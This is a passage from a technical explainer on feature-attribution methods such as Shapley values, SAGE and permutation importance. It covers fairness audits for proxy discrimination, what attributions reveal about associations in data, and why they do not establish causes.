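The test can miss a group of features that reveal race only in combination. It also does not check whether the model uses the feature, or whether the feature is relevant to repayment. Sharma mentions a US Federal Reserve definition that does consider relevance, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with a group. Sharma rejects this definition because the same feature could then be a proxy in one task but not in another. For the welding job, however, that is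 an advantage, because a welding test and a house price could reveal the same amount about race and be distinguishable only by their link to job performance.

### When a remedy moves the influence elsewhere

A developer whose model fails these tests may retrain it with a method designed to make it fairer. Grabowicz and colleagues found that such methods can induce discrimination. They compared several methods using logistic regression on simulated data and three real datasets.

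In one simulation, the outcome depended only on the feature $X_2$, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. A second feature, $X_1$, had no effect on the outcome, and an ordinary model did not use it. As the researchers increased the correlation between $X_1$ and the protected attribute, models trained under a fairness constraint relied more on $X_1$. Using $X_1$ to offset the group differences from $X_2$ let these models use $X_2$ more and predict more accurately within the constraint. Equalising outcomes therefore led the models to treat people differently based on an irrelevant feature, because that feature was correlated with their group.

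Two other methods, one that reweights the training data and one that adjusts the model's predictions, used the protected attribute directly. On the real data about criminal reoffending, German loans and American incomes, most of the methods either used the attribute or changed the influence of at least one of the features most closely associated with it. The reoffending results probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers strengthened the racial bias in the data by removing 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended.

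Their own remedy is to train the model with the protected attribute and then average its output over the attribute's overall distribution:

$$\hat y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{A'}\big[\hat y(x, A')\big]$$

For the clerks' interest rates, this gives $\beta_0 - x_1$ minus a constant, so the neighbourhood has no influence. It is also the insurance price when each group is weighted by its share of the population. But on the real data, most of the competing methods produced smaller gaps between groups. Whether this method is fairer depends on whether fairness concerns the outcomes or the reasons for them.

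### Outcomes or reasons

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) defines unfairness by outcomes and describes three standard criteria. Independence requires equal approval rates, separation requires equal error rates, and sufficiency requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group. A model generally cannot satisfy all three, as the COMPAS dispute showed, and the paper treats the choice between them as a matter of ethical values.

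Judging outcomes has the advantage that a developer cannot improve the result by rewriting the formula. Someone refused a loan is also no better off if the lender used a postcode instead of race. In this approach, attributions help to choose a remedy. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe a model in which income raises approval rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If being married helps men and hurts women, reducing its role would narrow the gap and raise women's approval rate.

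*Beyond Demographic Parity* objects that equal outcomes may require a model to prefer members of one group over better-qualified members of another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* adds that even when biases cancel out, individuals are subject to different rules because of their group.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, also focus on the reasons for a decision. They prove that when a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision for every real person although only one of them uses the protected attribute. A test for direct use would flag only that model. Sonna and Grastien therefore also call a decision biased if every set of facts sufficient to explain it either includes the protected attribute or applies only to members of one group.

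In one of their examples, a model trained on German credit data rates a man as a good risk. The explanation mentions that he is single and wants to buy a car. The data contain no single women who want a car loan, so the explanation applies only to men, even though it does not mention sex. But single women do buy cars, so the pattern may be an accident of the dataset, and this kind of test can wrongly count such a gap in the records as a proxy.

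Sonna and Grastien propose judging a model by whether it treats people of equal aptitude equally, where aptitude means a quality that matters for the task and does not depend on group membership. Their approach allows the same aptitude to show up as different facts in different groups. Someone still has to decide what counts as aptitude and how to recognise it, because neither can be calculated from the model's outputs.

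A disparate-impact or indirect-discrimination claim starts with a rule's outcome, and the defence then depends on the reasons for the rule. An audit that examines only the outcome or only the reasons therefore leaves out part of what the law considers.

### The order of the tests

An auditor can start with the tests that need the least data and the fewest assumptions:

1. **Measure the outcomes.** Calculate the group gap, approval rates and, if outcomes are available, error rates. Report the conditional score for the protected attribute alongside them.
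2. **Check for direct use.** If the model receives the attribute, change it while keeping the other inputs fixed.
3. **Find the features involved.** Run the equal-treatment test even if the average outcomes are equal, since biases can cancel out. Compare the average attributions to see which features matter most.
4. **Test those features as proxies.** Apply Sharma's test to each one, then train a classifier to predict the attribute from all of them together.
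5. **Compare the model with real outcomes.** If the records are trustworthy, calculate the distance to the nearest price or score without proxy discrimination, and divide it among the features.
6. **Ask for the justification.** The employer or lender should show that each suspect feature predicts performance or repayment within each group, and look for a less discriminatory alternative.
7. **Repeat the tests after any change.** Retraining may have shifted the influence to another feature.

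The auditor can then give the results to a lawyer, who has to apply the law that covers that type of decision in that place. The same lending model might raise no disparate-impact issue under the CFPB's reading of federal law but lead to a claim in New York or an indirect-discrimination case in the EU.

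## When an attribution shows an association in the data

An auditor wants to know how a particular model behaves, but a scientist usually uses a model to learn about the real world. Suppose a hospital has blood test results for patients who took a drug, and records of whether each patient recovered. A researcher trains a model $f$ to predict recovery from the test results, and wants to know which blood markers are associated with actual recovery. Attributions describe the model's output, so the researcher needs a reason to believe that they also reflect associations among patients.

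### From the model's output to the outcome

Conditional removal provides those grounds if the model is optimal. If $f$ returns the true probability of recovery, $p(y \mid x)$, for every combination of marker values, the value function becomes

$$v(S)=\sum_{x_{\bar S}} p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,f(x_S,x_{\bar S})=\sum_{x_{\bar S}} p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})=p(y\mid x_S)$$

This average of true probabilities is the true probability of recovery given only the known markers, by the laws of probability. Frye and colleagues derived this limit. A marker's Shapley value is then the average change in the true probability of recovery when the marker's value becomes known.

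If the model is not optimal, an extra term remains:

$$v(S)=p(y\mid x_S)+\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)-p(y\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

The extra term is the model's average error among patients who share the known values. These errors therefore distort the scores only when they don't cancel out within such a group.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proved a similar result for scores that measure accuracy over a whole dataset. In their method, SAGE, $v(S)$ is the reduction in the model's average error when it knows the features in $S$ instead of nothing. A common measure of error is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With this measure and an optimal model, $v(S)$ equals the mutual information $I(Y;X_S)$, the average amount by which knowing $X_S$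 reduces uncertainty about the outcome $Y$. The score for feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\;I(Y;X_i\mid X_S)$$

Each term is the information that feature $i$ adds for someone who already knows the features in $S$.

If we assume that the bank's model is optimal, its first example, with independent features, illustrates the scale. Since 60 per cent of applicants repay, the uncertainty about repayment is 0.971 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing about the steady job removes 0.069 bits, knowing about the debts removes 0.030, and knowing both removes 0.118. The SAGE scores are 0.078 for the job and 0.040 for the debts. Almost 90 per cent of the uncertainty remains when both features are known, which the earlier scores of 0.175 and 0.125 for one applicant did not show.

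With an optimal model, these scores are never negative. They also stay the same if the researcher rescales a feature without losing information, for example by replacing a gene count with its logarithm.

### A check against retrained models

Frye and colleagues tested the result on their drug-use survey. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes/no answers about other drugs, and calculated conditional attributions for this model. They then trained a separate forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of the ten answers. They used each forest's accuracy as $v(S)$ to calculate a second set of Shapley values, which measured how much accuracy each answer added on average when a model could learn from it.

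The two sets of scores agreed, so one fixed model with conditional removal reproduced what 1,024 retrained models had learned about the data. Marginal removal gave different scores. TreeSHAP's scores were close to the marginal ones but gave more credit to the most predictive answer, because trees tend to split on highly predictive features first.

This was a favourable case, because exact matching was possible. The researchers also compared random forests only with each other, so the test could not reveal a pattern that all random forests tend to miss.

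### When the model misses a real predictor

Real models are rarely optimal, as Covert and colleagues acknowledge. To see what can go wrong, suppose half of the hospital's patients have marker A and half have marker B, independently of each other. The true probabilities of recovery are:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A present | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The researcher trains a decision tree limited to one split, which splits on A and returns 0.30 or 0.70. Because the tree doesn't use B and B is unrelated to A, B scores zero under both marginal and conditional removal. Yet patients with B are 20 percentage points more likely to recover than patients without it.

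If the markers tend to occur together, conditional removal gives B some credit through A, but too little. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with either marker also have the other. The tree now returns 0.24 or 0.76, and its average output for patients with B is 0.66, but 72 per cent of them recover. The researcher can detect this error by comparing the average output with the recovery rate for these patients.

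This tree underfits, meaning it is too simple for the data. A flexible model can also miss the marker if there are too few patients. Suppose B raises the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and the records cover 20 patients with B and 20 without. The difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the training data may show no benefit. With 2,000 patients in each group, the standard error is 1.6 points.

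Overfitting causes the opposite mistake, because the model uses a feature unrelated to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The outcome and the feature $X_1$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model returns $X_1$ as its prediction. Always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 1, while the model's error is 2, so the score is $v(\{1\}) = 1 - 2 = -1$. A clearly negative score on new data is therefore a sign that the model is not optimal.

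Even a model that is optimal for its measure of error can ignore a variable that is related to the outcome. Suppose patients take ten days to recover on average whether or not they have a certain marker, but recovery times vary much more among those who have it. A model trained to minimise squared error needs to predict only the average, and the marker doesn't help with that. A score of zero for the marker is therefore correct, even though the marker and recovery time are related.

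These problems can occur even when a model is accurate. De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) point out in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* that an accurate model may leave out race when other features, such as address and medical history, are closely related to it. An explanation of that single model could suggest no racial bias, even if race is part of the process that produced the data. They argue that only retraining the model without a feature can guarantee that features with positive scores are real predictors.

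The proof does not hold for every alternative. If a model has the lowest possible squared error, its outputs match the true averages for all realistic inputs. Replacing one feature with values that are likely given the others produces only realistic inputs, so the error cannot rise if the feature adds no information beyond the others. But real models only approximate this optimum, and a result may depend on which of several related features one model uses. Retraining several models shows whether it does.

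### Associated at all, or informative beyond the rest?

Even with an optimal model, "is this marker important?" can mean two things. A doctor may want to know whether a marker is associated with recovery at all. Or the doctor may want to know whether measuring it would improve a prediction that already uses all the other markers. *Null importance* (2026) expresses the two ways of being unimportant in terms of mutual information:

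$$\text{no association: } I(X_j;Y)=0\qquad\qquad \text{no added information: } I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$$

Here $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $X_j$. Neither condition implies the other, as Ewald and colleagues show with two examples.

In the first, the outcome depends on two features only jointly. Suppose patients recover if they have exactly one of markers A and B, and each marker is present in half of the patients, independently of the other:

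| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | No recovery | Recovery |
| A present | Recovery | No recovery |

Half of the patients with A recover, as do half of those without it, so A is not associated with recovery. The same is true of B. But someone who knows both whether a patient has A and whether they have B can predict with certainty whether the patient will recover.

The other example has redundant features. Suppose recovery depends only on A, and B is a copy of A. Each marker predicts recovery perfectly, but adds nothing for someone who knows the other. The information in each marker, in bits, is:

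| | Marker alone | Marker added to the other | SAGE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends on both jointly | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Markers are copies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The SAGE score is the average of the first two columns, so it is the same in both cases. A researcher can't tell from this score alone whether a hospital needs both blood tests or could drop either one.

### Which score answers which question

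Several common scores focus on one of the two questions:

- **Single-feature model:** train a model on one feature and compare it with always predicting the average.
- **Permutation importance:** shuffle one feature's column in the test data and measure how much the error rises.
- **Conditional permutation importance:** do the same, but replace the column with values drawn to fit the other features.
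- **Leave-one-out retraining:** retrain the model without the feature and measure how much the error rises.

A single-feature model tests for association. Ewald and colleagues note that a direct test, such as a test of mutual information, would also do this, and that SAGE's marginal value function is arguably too complex for this purpose.

Conditional permutation and leave-one-out retraining both test whether a marker adds information beyond the other markers. With conditional permutation, a nonzero score is evidence of added information even if the model is poor. If the marker adds nothing, the redrawn values are related to the outcome in the same way as the real ones, so swapping them in can't change any model's expected error. This holds only if the new values are drawn from the right distribution, which is the estimation problem discussed earlier. Leave-one-out retraining avoids that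 problem, but the models trained with and without the marker must both be close to optimal.

Researchers disagree about what ordinary permutation importance measures. Because shuffling a column breaks its connection with everything else, Ewald and colleagues linked it to association, though only under strong assumptions about how the features are related. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that for an optimal model it tests for added information instead. An optimal model uses exactly the features that add information, so shuffling one of them raises the error, while shuffling any other feature changes no predictions. The proof requires that no feature is an exact function of the others. For numerical outcomes, it also assumes that the features affect only the average outcome, not the spread around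 it.

A simulation by Ewald and colleagues partly supports both sides. They generated 10,000 records in which the outcome depended on features $X_4$ and $X_5$. $X_3$ was closely related to $X_4$, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ were nearly identical and unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance detected $X_4$ and $X_5$ but missed $X_3$, although $X_3$ is associated with the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues' result predicts this, since $X_3$ adds no information about the outcome once $X_4$ is known.

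However, permutation importance also flagged $X_1$ and $X_2$ for a linear model that explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in the test data. The model's formula included $0.36X_1 - 0.36X_2$. These two terms almost cancel out in real records, but shuffling either column prevents this. A model can therefore predict almost perfectly and still be too far from optimal for ordinary permutation importance to be reliable.

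Reyero Lobo and colleagues also criticise conditional SAGE. In their example, two features have a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome depends on only one of them. In theory, conditional SAGE still gives the other feature 18 per cent of the explained variance, half the square of 0.6. They warn that this can lead to false discoveries. But the feature is associated with the outcome, so the score misleads only researchers who take it to measure the information the feature adds. The names of the two versions of SAGE make this mistake easier, because for an optimal model the marginal version is the one that gives zero to features that add no information.

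The difference also appears in real data on daily bicycle rentals. Permutation importance and leave-one-out retraining gave the year a score of about zero, whereas conditional SAGE and a single-feature model did not. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the year is unimportant. But the version of the data that Ewald and colleagues used also has a column for the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. If Reyero Lobo and colleagues kept that column in their later study, the scores near zero show only that the year is redundant, and rentals may still have differed considerably between years.

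| Score | Tests for association | Tests for added information | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature model | Yes | No | Model close to optimal |
| Permutation importance | No | Yes | Model very close to optimal |
| Conditional permutation importance | No | Yes | Accurate redrawn values |
| Leave-one-out retraining | No | Yes | Both models close to optimal |
| Marginal SAGE | No | Yes | Model very close to optimal |
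| Conditional SAGE | Mixes both | Mixes both | Model close to optimal, accurate conditional averages |

A nonzero conditional SAGE score from an optimal model means that the feature is informative about the outcome given at least one subset of the other features, possibly the empty subset. A score of zero is strong evidence of no association only if the model predicts the outcome's full probability distribution, since a model that predicts only averages can miss differences in spread.

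Different methods can also measure the same quantity on different scales. With squared error and an optimal model, conditional permutation importance is exactly twice the leave-one-out score, so a researcher should halve it before comparing the two.

### How certain is the score?

Researchers should calculate these scores on data that was not used to train the model. Ewald and colleagues cite experiments in which features made of random noise looked important on the training data.

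The right measure of uncertainty depends on what the researcher is making a claim about. Burk and colleagues distinguish between one trained model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the population behind the data. Comparing errors for individual patients in one test set supports a claim about one model. To make a claim about the algorithm, the researcher has to split the data repeatedly, retrain the model each time, and measure how much the scores vary.

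The training sets in these repeated splits overlap, which makes the scores look more consistent than they are. A standard correction therefore increases their variance. If $J$ is the number of splits and $s^2$ is the variance of the scores across them, the corrected variance of the average score is

$$\Big(\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)s^2$$

With 25 splits that each use 90 per cent of the data for training, the correction nearly doubles the standard error. Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation for this design.

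A claim about the population needs a score that does not depend on any particular algorithm. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's importance as the difference in performance between the best possible models with and without that feature, keeping all the other features in both. The researcher estimates this difference by training two flexible models and comparing them on held-out data. Performance hardly changes near its maximum, so small errors in the models have little effect on the estimate. This makes valid confidence intervals possible if the models approach the best possible ones fast enough as the data grow.

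When the true importance is zero, the two best models are identical, their random errors largely cancel out, and the usual formula for the interval no longer works. Williamson and colleagues solve this by evaluating the two models on separate parts of the data. This reduces precision, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that this version leads to far fewer discoveries.

To test conditional permutation importance, a researcher can compare each patient's prediction error before and after redrawing the marker and apply a paired test to the differences. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for ordinary permutation importance, and they cite research showing that a simple t-test gives too many false positives, particularly when features are highly correlated.

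Intervals for Shapley-based scores can understate the uncertainty. The intervals that Covert and colleagues proposed for SAGE cover only the error from the algorithm's random sampling, so running it for longer makes them as narrow as the researcher likes, even with data from only 50 patients. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides intervals that also account for the limited data, but they were too narrow in a simulation with two closely related features. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 77 per cent of the time for one feature and 70 per cent for the other. The method still detected both features reliably, because their true scores were far from zero.

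Testing many features can also produce many false positives. If a researcher tests 1,000 markers that are all unrelated to recovery, about 50 will pass a test at the 5 per cent level. Two common corrections are Holm's method, which limits the chance of making even one false discovery, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among those reported.

Suppose a study tests ten markers, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It accepts two markers, because the third p-value, 0.012, is greater than 0.05/8. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/10$ and accepts every marker up to the last one that passes. It accepts four, because 0.018 is below 0.020 but 0.030 is above 0.025.

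Burk and colleagues suggest the less strict approach for exploratory research, such as choosing markers for further study, and the stricter one for confirming a finding. They suggest the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, a more cautious version of Benjamini–Hochberg, when the tests may depend on one another in arbitrary ways, as can happen with related markers.

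## Why an attribution does not establish a cause

Suppose the model is close to optimal, and the hospital's researcher finds that a blood marker has a high score for recovery. A doctor still can't tell from the score whether raising the marker would help patients recover, because the score comes from patients whose markers were already high, not from patients whose markers a doctor had raised.

### Typing in a value, learning it, or bringing it about

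Take a model $f$ that uses body temperature and other symptoms to estimate the probability that a person has flu. Let $Y$ be whether the person really has flu. There are three different questions about a temperature of 39 °C:

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How does the output change if someone types in 39 °C? | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ |
| What should we expect if we learn that a person's temperature is 39 °C? | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$ |
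| What would happen if something raised a person's temperature to 39 °C? | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ |

Entering a temperature of 39 °C raises the model's estimate of the chance of flu, and a fever is evidence of flu. But raising someone's temperature with a hot bath doesn't give them flu, and lowering a fever with a pill doesn't cure the flu.

"Interventional" SHAP, or marginal removal, measures only how the model's output responds to its inputs, because its intervention changes the values entered into the program, not the person they describe. Janzing and colleagues point out that, outside the computer, the predicted attribute may cause the features, as flu causes fever.

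Two attribution methods can give the same feature value scores with opposite signs. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) explained a diabetes model's prediction for a 30-year-old, whose estimated probability was 0.235. SHAP, which they describe as measuring the effect of altering a feature, gave the person's age a positive score. Their own method, which measures how much learning a feature's value should change a guess about the model's output, gave it a negative score. Both scores could be correct. Thirty-year-olds may tend to get low predictions even if entering 30 as the age, with this person's other values unchanged, raises the prediction. Neither score shows how growing older affects anyone's risk of diabetes.

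### Three causal stories for the same data

Suppose the equation $Y = 2X_1 + \text{noise}$ describes a real mechanism, so raising $X_1$ by one unit raises the outcome $Y$ by 2. Another feature, $A$, has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best model for predicting the average $Y$ is $f = 2X_1$, which ignores $A$. For someone with $x_1 = a = 1$, the conditional score for $A$ is 0.6, by the same calculation as for age in the lender's model.

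Three mechanisms could have produced the correlation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
A \text{ causes } X_1:&\quad X_1 = 0.6A + U\\
X_1 \text{ causes } A:&\quad A = 0.6X_1 + U\\
\text{a hidden factor } Z \text{ causes both}:&\quad X_1 = \sqrt{0.6}\,Z + U_1,\quad A = \sqrt{0.6}\,Z + U_2
\end{aligned}
$$

The $U$ terms are independent noise, scaled to keep each standard deviation at 1. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, suggest everyday examples of all three:

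| Story | $A$, $X_1$ and $Y$ | Effect on $Y$ of raising $A$ by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ causes $X_1$ | Season, temperature, bicycle rentals | $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ |
| $X_1$ causes $A$ | Temperature, season, hotel occupancy | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | Obesity, sleep apnoea, hours of sleep | 0 |

In the second story, an unusually warm day in winter doesn't fill the hotels, because guests come for the season. In the third, a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea, and then losing weight would not improve sleep. Heskes and colleagues note that the more common view is that obesity and apnoea affect each other.

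$A$, $X_1$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution in all three stories, so no calculation that uses only the data can distinguish them, whether it is a Shapley value, a correlation or a regression. More records would not help. The conditional score of 0.6 is half the effect of raising $A$ in the first story and should be zero in the other two. The marginal score for $A$ is always zero, which is correct for the second and third stories but misses the effect that $A$ has through $X_1$ in the first.

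### A treatment that goes with more deaths

Getting the direction of an effect wrong can be worse than getting its size wrong. Frye and colleagues generated artificial data with two yes/no features, which one can think of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Both features went with higher mortality, but among patients with the same severity, mortality was slightly lower with intensive treatment. These made-up figures for 1,000 patients show how that can happen:

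| | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 40 of 400 died (10%) | 8 of 100 died (8%) |
| Severe disease | 50 of 100 died (50%) | 192 of 400 died (48%) |
| All patients | 90 of 500 died (18%) | 200 of 500 died (40%) |

Doctors gave intensive treatment mostly to the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Suppose a model returns exactly these death rates. For a severely ill patient who had intensive treatment, conditional removal gives the treatment a score of +0.053, which could be misread as meaning that the treatment increased the risk of death. Marginal removal gives a score of −0.01.

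Frye and colleagues used their data to argue against marginal removal. When they divided the model's accuracy between the features, the treatment's marginal share was negative, even though knowing the treatment helps predict who will die. Their objection is sound for prediction, but the negative score for the patient above would be more useful to a doctor choosing a treatment. If severity is the only reason the two treatment groups differ, 28 per cent of patients would die if everyone had intensive treatment, compared with 30 per cent if nobody did.

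This doesn't make marginal scores causal either. Suppose the rows recorded whether a patient developed a complication after treatment began, instead of how ill they were beforehand, and that doctors had assigned treatments at random. The counts, the model and both scores would be the same as before, but intensive treatment would now have raised the complication rate from 20 to 80 per cent and the death rate from 18 to 40 per cent. Comparing patients with the same complication status would hide most of this harm.

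The same problem arises in real medical studies. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (2026) used SHAP to explain predictions of how patients would respond to GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. According to the paper, influential predictors may be markers of disease severity or treatment complexity rather than causes of the response.

### A score for something unrelated to the outcome

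A feature can also get a negative score when it is unrelated to the outcome. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and carbohydrate intake. In a simplified version, one patient in ten has diabetes. Half the patients ate a carbohydrate-rich breakfast, regardless of whether they have diabetes, and either diabetes or the breakfast is enough to cause high glucose.

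Among all patients with high glucose, 18 per cent have diabetes. Among those who also had the rich breakfast, only 10 per cent do, because the breakfast already accounts for the high reading. For a patient with high glucose and a rich breakfast, an optimal model therefore gives these values:

$$v(\varnothing)=0.10,\quad v(\text{breakfast})=0.10,\quad v(\text{glucose})=0.18,\quad v(\text{both})=0.10$$

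The breakfast's conditional score is $\tfrac12(0 - 0.08) = -0.04$. A reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes, although in this example they have no connection with it.

Statisticians call a variable like breakfast a suppressor because including it removes irrelevant variation from the glucose reading. *cc-Shapley* points out that not every negative score comes from a suppressor, and that telling which ones do requires knowing how the features came about. Better data or a better model would not fix this, since the model in the example is already optimal.

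### Fixing the order of the features

An analyst who already knows something about the causes can build it into the scores. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, do this by restricting the orders in which the features come to light. An ordinary Shapley value gives every order the same weight. An asymmetric one gives each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$ that the analyst chooses:

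$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\Big[v\big(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^\pi\big)\Big]$$

$P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order. The analyst can give zero weight to every order in which an effect comes before its cause. The value function still uses conditional removal. The scores still add up to the same total but no longer satisfy the symmetry axiom.

If $A$ causes $X_1$, the only order left puts $A$ first. $A$'s score is then 1.2, which is the real effect of raising it by one unit, and $X_1$'s score is the remaining 0.8. If $X_1$ causes $A$, $X_1$ comes first and $A$'s score is zero.

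The method needs only a partial order of the features. For a model of income trained on census data, the researchers placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Much of the information about income in the later features can be predicted from sex, and the asymmetric score attributes that information to sex.

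Placing age before occupation is easy to defend, because occupation doesn't change a person's age. But putting a feature first doesn't make its score a measure of its causal effect. In a single census, older people also belong to earlier generations, so the score for age mixes the effect of growing older with the effect of having been born earlier.

Reversing the order can help with an audit. In one simulated dataset of college admissions, 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women got in, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second dataset, men at the college also recommended other men, but the records didn't include these referrals. When gender came after department, its score was zero in the first dataset and clearly above zero in the second, so the scores revealed the unrecorded referrals.

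The test assumes that the department is an acceptable reason for the difference and that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and admission. For example, if stronger applicants chose the competitive department, men and women within a department could differ in ability. Gender could then get a nonzero score even if the college ignored it.

### Using a causal diagram

Asymmetric values can't handle the third story, because neither $A$ nor $X_1$ causes the other and there is no order to impose. $A$ keeps its conditional score of 0.6. Heskes and colleagues solve this by changing the value function instead of the order:

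$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

This looks like the formula Janzing and colleagues used, but here the intervention changes the feature in the world. The withheld features then respond as a causal diagram specifies. If $A$ causes $X_1$, setting $A$ to 1 raises the average of $X_1$ to 0.6. If it doesn't, $X_1$ stays as it was. These causal Shapley values use all the orders and satisfy all four axioms. An analyst can also combine the two methods, using the diagram for $v(S)$ and putting causes first. For $x_1 = a = 1$, the scores for $A$ are:

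| | $A$ causes $X_1$ | $X_1$ causes $A$ | Hidden factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asymmetric | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Causal | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal, with causes first | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Real effect of raising $A$ by one unit | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The causal score in the first story is half the real effect because $A$ comes second in half of the orders, and in those orders $X_1$ is already fixed, so $A$ cannot change it.

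Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and their model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 °C is mild for December and cool for October. Asymmetric scores attributed them mostly to the season, and causal scores divided the credit between season and temperature. The researchers find the causal division the most natural explanation, but say user studies should check whether such explanations meet people's needs.

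A complete causal diagram is rarely available, and even with one, the data may not be enough to work out every effect. The practical version of the method instead requires the analyst to put groups of features in a rough causal order, such as the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. For each group whose members are related but have no order, the analyst must also decide whether they share a hidden cause or influence one another. The analyst must then estimate the necessary averages from data, which involves all the difficulties of conditional removal.

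Even with a correct causal diagram of the features, an attribution measures only their effects on the model's output. If the flu model used temperature alone, temperature would get the entire causal score, because changing a person's temperature changes the model's output. To conclude that changing temperature also changes whether the person has flu, the analyst has to rule out that flu affects temperature and that something unrecorded affects both.

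### When the diagram is wrong

Suppose a hidden factor links $A$ and $X_1$, but the analyst's diagram has an arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ instead. The causal score for $A$ is then 0.6 and the asymmetric score is 1.2, even though raising $A$ would have no effect. The data fit the wrong diagram perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the data.

For the severely ill patient, the sign of the causal score for intensive treatment depends on the causal diagram. The score is −0.007 if severity influences the choice of treatment, but +0.05, calculated from the same numbers, if the treatment influences complications. Frye, Rowat and Feige accept that incorrect causal relationships "would negate the benefits" of their approach, and advise analysts to have a domain expert verify the relationships first.

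Asymmetric scores are also sensitive to a milder mistake, which is adding a causal arrow with a strength of zero. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature scores 0.25. If the analyst adds a zero-strength arrow between the features, the causal scores stay at 0.25, but the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 0.5. They therefore consider asymmetric scores more suitable when there is a clear order in time.

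Some methods try to learn the diagram from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm, which tests whether features are still related once others are known, and then estimates the strength of each causal link. Such tests can reveal the direction of some arrows in larger datasets, but they can't tell the three stories apart, because in all three $A$ and $Y$ are related only until $X_1$ is known. Frye, Rowat and Feige write that the performance of methods that learn the diagram varies greatly.

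### How often researchers read scores as causes

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in applied papers and that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions:

- a feature caused the prediction
- raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score
- one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon

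The second is often false even as a description of the model. With $f = 2X_1$, someone with $x_1 = 3$ has a marginal score of 6 for $X_1$, but raising $X_1$ by one unit changes the output by 2.

The closest thing to a count of these misreadings comes from business research. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that relied on SHAP or LIME, 94 per cent of which used SHAP, and found that 42.5 per cent treated the explanations as evidence about the real outcome and not just the model. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the rest. A typical claim was that a positive SHAP value means a variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome.

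The 42.5 per cent includes papers that claimed only an association, which conditional scores from a good model can support, so it is not the rate at which papers misread attributions as causes. But several of the typical claims recommend actions to improve the outcome, and those recommendations make sense only if the feature is a cause.

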